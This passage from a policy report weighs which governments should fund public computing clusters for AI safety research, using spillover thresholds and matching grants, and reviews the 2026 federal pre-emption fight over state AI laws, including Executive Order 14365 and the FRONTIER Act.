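By the output measure, the US government should pay for a cluster worth $5 billion to the world, but California should not. If the cluster were worth $1 billion, twice its cost, no government in the table would have reason to build it alone. The United States, the European Union and Britain together produce about 48 per cent of world output. If they shared the cost in proportion to output, each would gain from a cluster worth more than about $1.05 billion to the world, though each would still prefer the others to pay.

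Safety research mostly reduces the chance of harm, so the thresholds are easier to judge as probabilities. Suppose the research might prevent a disaster that would cost the world $1 trillion. Based on its share of world output, California should pay if the cluster would reduce the disaster's likelihood by at least 1.4 percentage points. For the United States, a reduction of 0.19 points, or about 1 in 500, would be enough.

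The example leaves out several things that would change California's decision:

- **Other uses.** A cluster can also serve medical research and train students. If those uses brought Californians $400 million in benefits, safety research would have to justify only the remaining $100 million, and the threshold by output would fall to $2.8 billion. This is another reason why New York could raise money more easily for a machine with a general purpose.
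- **Running costs.** A $300 million machine would cost about $35 million a year to run, by the earlier estimate for CalCompute, so the full cost of this cluster would be well over $500 million.
- **Replacement.** Some of the research might happen anyway on another government's machine, which would reduce the benefit of building this one.
- **California's unusual position.** The state's economy depends on AI companies more than most, so a disaster that damaged them could cost it far more than 3.6 per cent of the total.
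- **Concern for others.** Many Californians would willingly pay to protect people elsewhere.

The calculation also cannot show how much safety research is worth, which is the largest uncertainty. Reasonable estimates could fall above or below any threshold in the table.

Economists' usual remedy for spillovers is a matching grant, in which a central government pays part of the cost of a local project. Agrawal and colleagues explain that the central government's share should rise with the benefit to outsiders. California has about 14 per cent of US output, so the federal government would pay 86 per cent of the $500 million and California would pay the rest, about $70 million. The state would then have the same threshold as the nation, $1.9 billion. The European Union already makes similar grants, paying up to half the price of a supercomputer in a member state. There is no world government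 to make such grants to nations, so they have to pool money voluntarily, as Britain and its partners did for the Alignment Project.

### Why a state might still act

California's proximity to the developers is an advantage that the calculation omits. By the state's count, 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are in California. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) argued that a state with so many leading companies and research institutions has both the ability and the responsibility to help keep the technology safe. Evaluators who worked permanently at a developer's offices would need a legal right to enter, which a state can grant for companies within its territory.

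States also have universities with staff, buildings and machines. New York could start running its first computer quickly because a campus already had space for it. A national programme can use the same campuses but must choose among them, which takes time and causes disputes.

The strongest argument for state provision in 2026 was that Congress had not acted. Newsom gave this as a reason for his September order, which required the Government Operations Agency to publish its criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027. New York and Illinois had already adopted laws similar to California's SB 53, and *Trust but Verify* argues that California's experience can provide evidence for a federal law. *Fiscal equivalence* would justify waiting for a larger government only if that government were likely to act.

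However, state experiments have been cautious. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), found that the strictest state bills on frontier AI had failed by June 2026. The bills that became law were modest and mostly followed what companies already did. Legislators can learn more from these laws about writing reporting rules than about the compulsory testing that California is now considering.

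Having several funders also protects researchers if one withdraws. If three funders each have a one-in-four chance of ending their programmes within five years, and they decide independently, the chance that all three will do so is 1 in 64. In practice it is higher, because a recession or a slump in technology shares could lead all three to cut spending at once. The programmes would also have to be large enough to replace one another. A single copy of the open-weight model Kimi K3 needs at least 70 H100 chips, so researchers who lost access to a cluster of 80 could not run it on two clusters of 40 unless they could combine them.

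State officials might also weaken oversight to attract companies. Oates reviewed evidence on a similar worry from the 1980s, when the US government gave states some environmental powers. A handful of studies found no resulting fall in spending on pollution control or in environmental quality. This is mildly reassuring, but there are only a few frontier developers, and losing one would hurt a state more than losing an ordinary factory. However, a developer gains less by moving if the state's rules cover every company that sells there.

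### Where states fall short

A $500 million cluster would cost about 0.14 per cent of California's spending in 2026–27, but 5 per cent of a $10 billion state budget, so few states could consider one. Nearly all states must also balance their operating budgets, so they tend to cut spending in a recession, when the federal government can borrow. California is especially exposed because it relies heavily on income tax from high earners, whose incomes rise and fall with share prices. A slump in AI shares could leave the state short of money for testing just as developers were cutting their own safety staff.

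Borrowing would help with part of the cost. Oates considers it sensible for states to pay for infrastructure with bonds, because this spreads the payments over the years people use it. A data centre and its power supply might last 20 or 30 years, but GPUs become outdated in about five, so a state that financed them with long-term bonds would still be paying for them after replacing them.

Running several small clusters instead of one large one wastes fairly little money. Under the staffing assumptions for CalCompute, five clusters of 1,000 GPUs each would need 100 people at $20 million a year, while one cluster of about 5,000 would need 40 people at $8 million. The extra $12 million is about 11 per cent of what the five clusters would cost each year. Duplicating testing teams is more harmful, because few people can design a good test for biological or cyber risks and five agencies would compete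 to hire them. A second team may catch the first one's mistakes, but every developer would have to answer similar questions from each agency.

State testers have less access to classified information than federal testers. To judge whether a model gives dangerous help with a weapon, a tester may need to know which technical obstacles stop people from building one, and national governments classify much of that knowledge. The US government can give state employees security clearances, as it does for some police and emergency staff. But federal officials decide who receives one, so a state could not rely on clearances in a dispute with Washington. This matters much less for research on deception or for tests of how well companies control their AI agents.

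Residence rules are a weakness of both state and national programmes. They make sense if the funder mainly wants local jobs and training. But if a funder of published safety research turns down the best proposal because it comes from abroad and supports a weaker one at home, its own residents are worse off too.

States may also find it harder to charge developers for a cluster. Agrawal and colleagues explain that local governments tend to keep taxes low when the businesses they tax can leave, while a national tax gives businesses no reason to move between states. A levy of about 0.05 per cent of research spending could fund a small CalCompute, and it is too low to make a company move by itself. A much larger levy could, especially if the state also required strict testing.

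### Federal pre-emption in late 2026

By the end of November 2026, Congress had passed no law that pre-empted, or overrode, state AI laws in general, although the White House had been seeking one for more than a year. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a pause on state AI laws, and that December Republicans failed to add pre-emption to a defence bill, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation*.

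President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, on 11 December 2025. He told the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also ordered officials to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws, and to consider attaching similar conditions to other grants. One of his complaints was that state laws sometimes "impermissibly regulate beyond State borders". This is the spillover argument applied to the costs that one state's rules impose on companies and customers elsewhere.

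An executive order cannot override state law by itself. Overriding it takes a successful lawsuit, a regulation within an agency's existing powers or an act of Congress, according to Mondaq's *The Federal AI Preemption Push*. The Federal Trade Commission took a step towards the regulatory route in July 2026, when it sought comments on a statement that federal law overrides measures like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no such authority, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

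Federal pressure has nevertheless changed some states' decisions. Colorado replaced its law with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and the AI company xAI. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) reports that Virginia's legislators held back on AI bills partly because they might lose broadband money, even though the Commerce Department had missed its deadline for naming the state laws it considered onerous. In Utah, a frontier AI bill failed in the state senate after the administration sent a letter opposing it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). California has resisted with some success. A district court refused xAI's request to block a state law on disclosing training data, and the state then defended that decision on appeal,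 according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*.

The main proposal in Congress comes from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (June 2026) reported on their first draft. Their later FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers regarding risk transparency, independent auditing and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (July 2026) names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets. The word "new" leaves some doubt about whether the Act would block rules already in force, which a court might have to resolve.

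In exchange, the FRONTIER Act would have a Commerce Department official license verification organisations and would let the department suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. State attorneys general could receive incident reports and seek penalties of up to $1 million a day. But only developers that had spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years, and had revenues above $5 billion, would have to hire a verification organisation. For a company spending $1 billion a year, the federal bill would require only an annual audit of whether it followed its own safety framework, whereas California's AB 1 would place evaluators on its premises.

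Democrats will control the House from January 2027, and Trahan is rewriting the bill for them. Her November version would set minimum standards that states could exceed. This would protect most of California's plans, although somebody would have to decide whether a state rule was stricter or just different. Trump wants a "minimally burdensome" national standard and could veto such a bill, so the legal uncertainty may well last through 2027.

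Public computing power is much safer from pre-emption than testing powers. Trump's order told his advisers not to propose overriding state laws on what states buy and use, or on AI computing infrastructure, apart from general permitting reforms. The FRONTIER Act's pre-emption clause concerns duties on developers, so California could still build CalCompute and let researchers use it. The proposed surcharge on verification fees would be more vulnerable, because it depends on a market that federal law could take over.

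### Dividing the roles

Different governments can supply the machines, the testing powers and the research money. States and universities could run the machines with matching grants from the national government. Governments with authority over the developers could hold the testing powers, and nations could pool research funds open to applicants anywhere.

This would solve the residence problem, since funding could go to researchers who have no right to use the local public machine. It would also help with secrecy, because a national body could run the tests that require classified information and leave other tests to state or private evaluators. If Congress overrode California's testing rules, CalCompute could still serve researchers and might take work from federally licensed testers.

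Governments could also open a small part of their existing machines to foreign safety researchers. Five per cent of Isambard-AI, JUPITER and Empire AI would supply about 13 million GPU-hours a year if fully used, nearly five times what Amazon's credits for the Alignment Project would buy at $2.50 an hour. JUPITER would provide four-fifths of the hours, so European governments would need something in return, such as access to AISI's tests or a British contribution to running costs.

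Matching grants would make state budgets less of a problem, but could make states less independent. Trump's order allows agencies to consider refusing discretionary grants to states that enforce AI laws he opposes. If Washington paid 86 per cent of the price of California's cluster, federal officials could threaten to withdraw the money unless the state stopped enforcing its testing law. California could reduce this risk by paying for the testers' share of the machine with state money. A tenth of the 1,000-GPU cluster would cost about $2.1 million a year.

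Dividing the roles would also cause delays if the people entitled to test a model had to negotiate for computing power after an incident. They would need an agreement in advance about how many GPUs they could claim, how quickly, and whose projects would stop to make room. Legislators would have to make one body responsible for urgent tests, or each government might assume that another was doing them.

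No division of roles would secure foreign access to closed American models. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power behind frontier systems. They think smaller countries can realistically control how they run and deploy models but cannot train their own as fast as the leaders do. Governments can share testing without building a joint laboratory, as AISI and CAISI did when they published a joint assessment of Kimi K3 a week after Moonshot released it.
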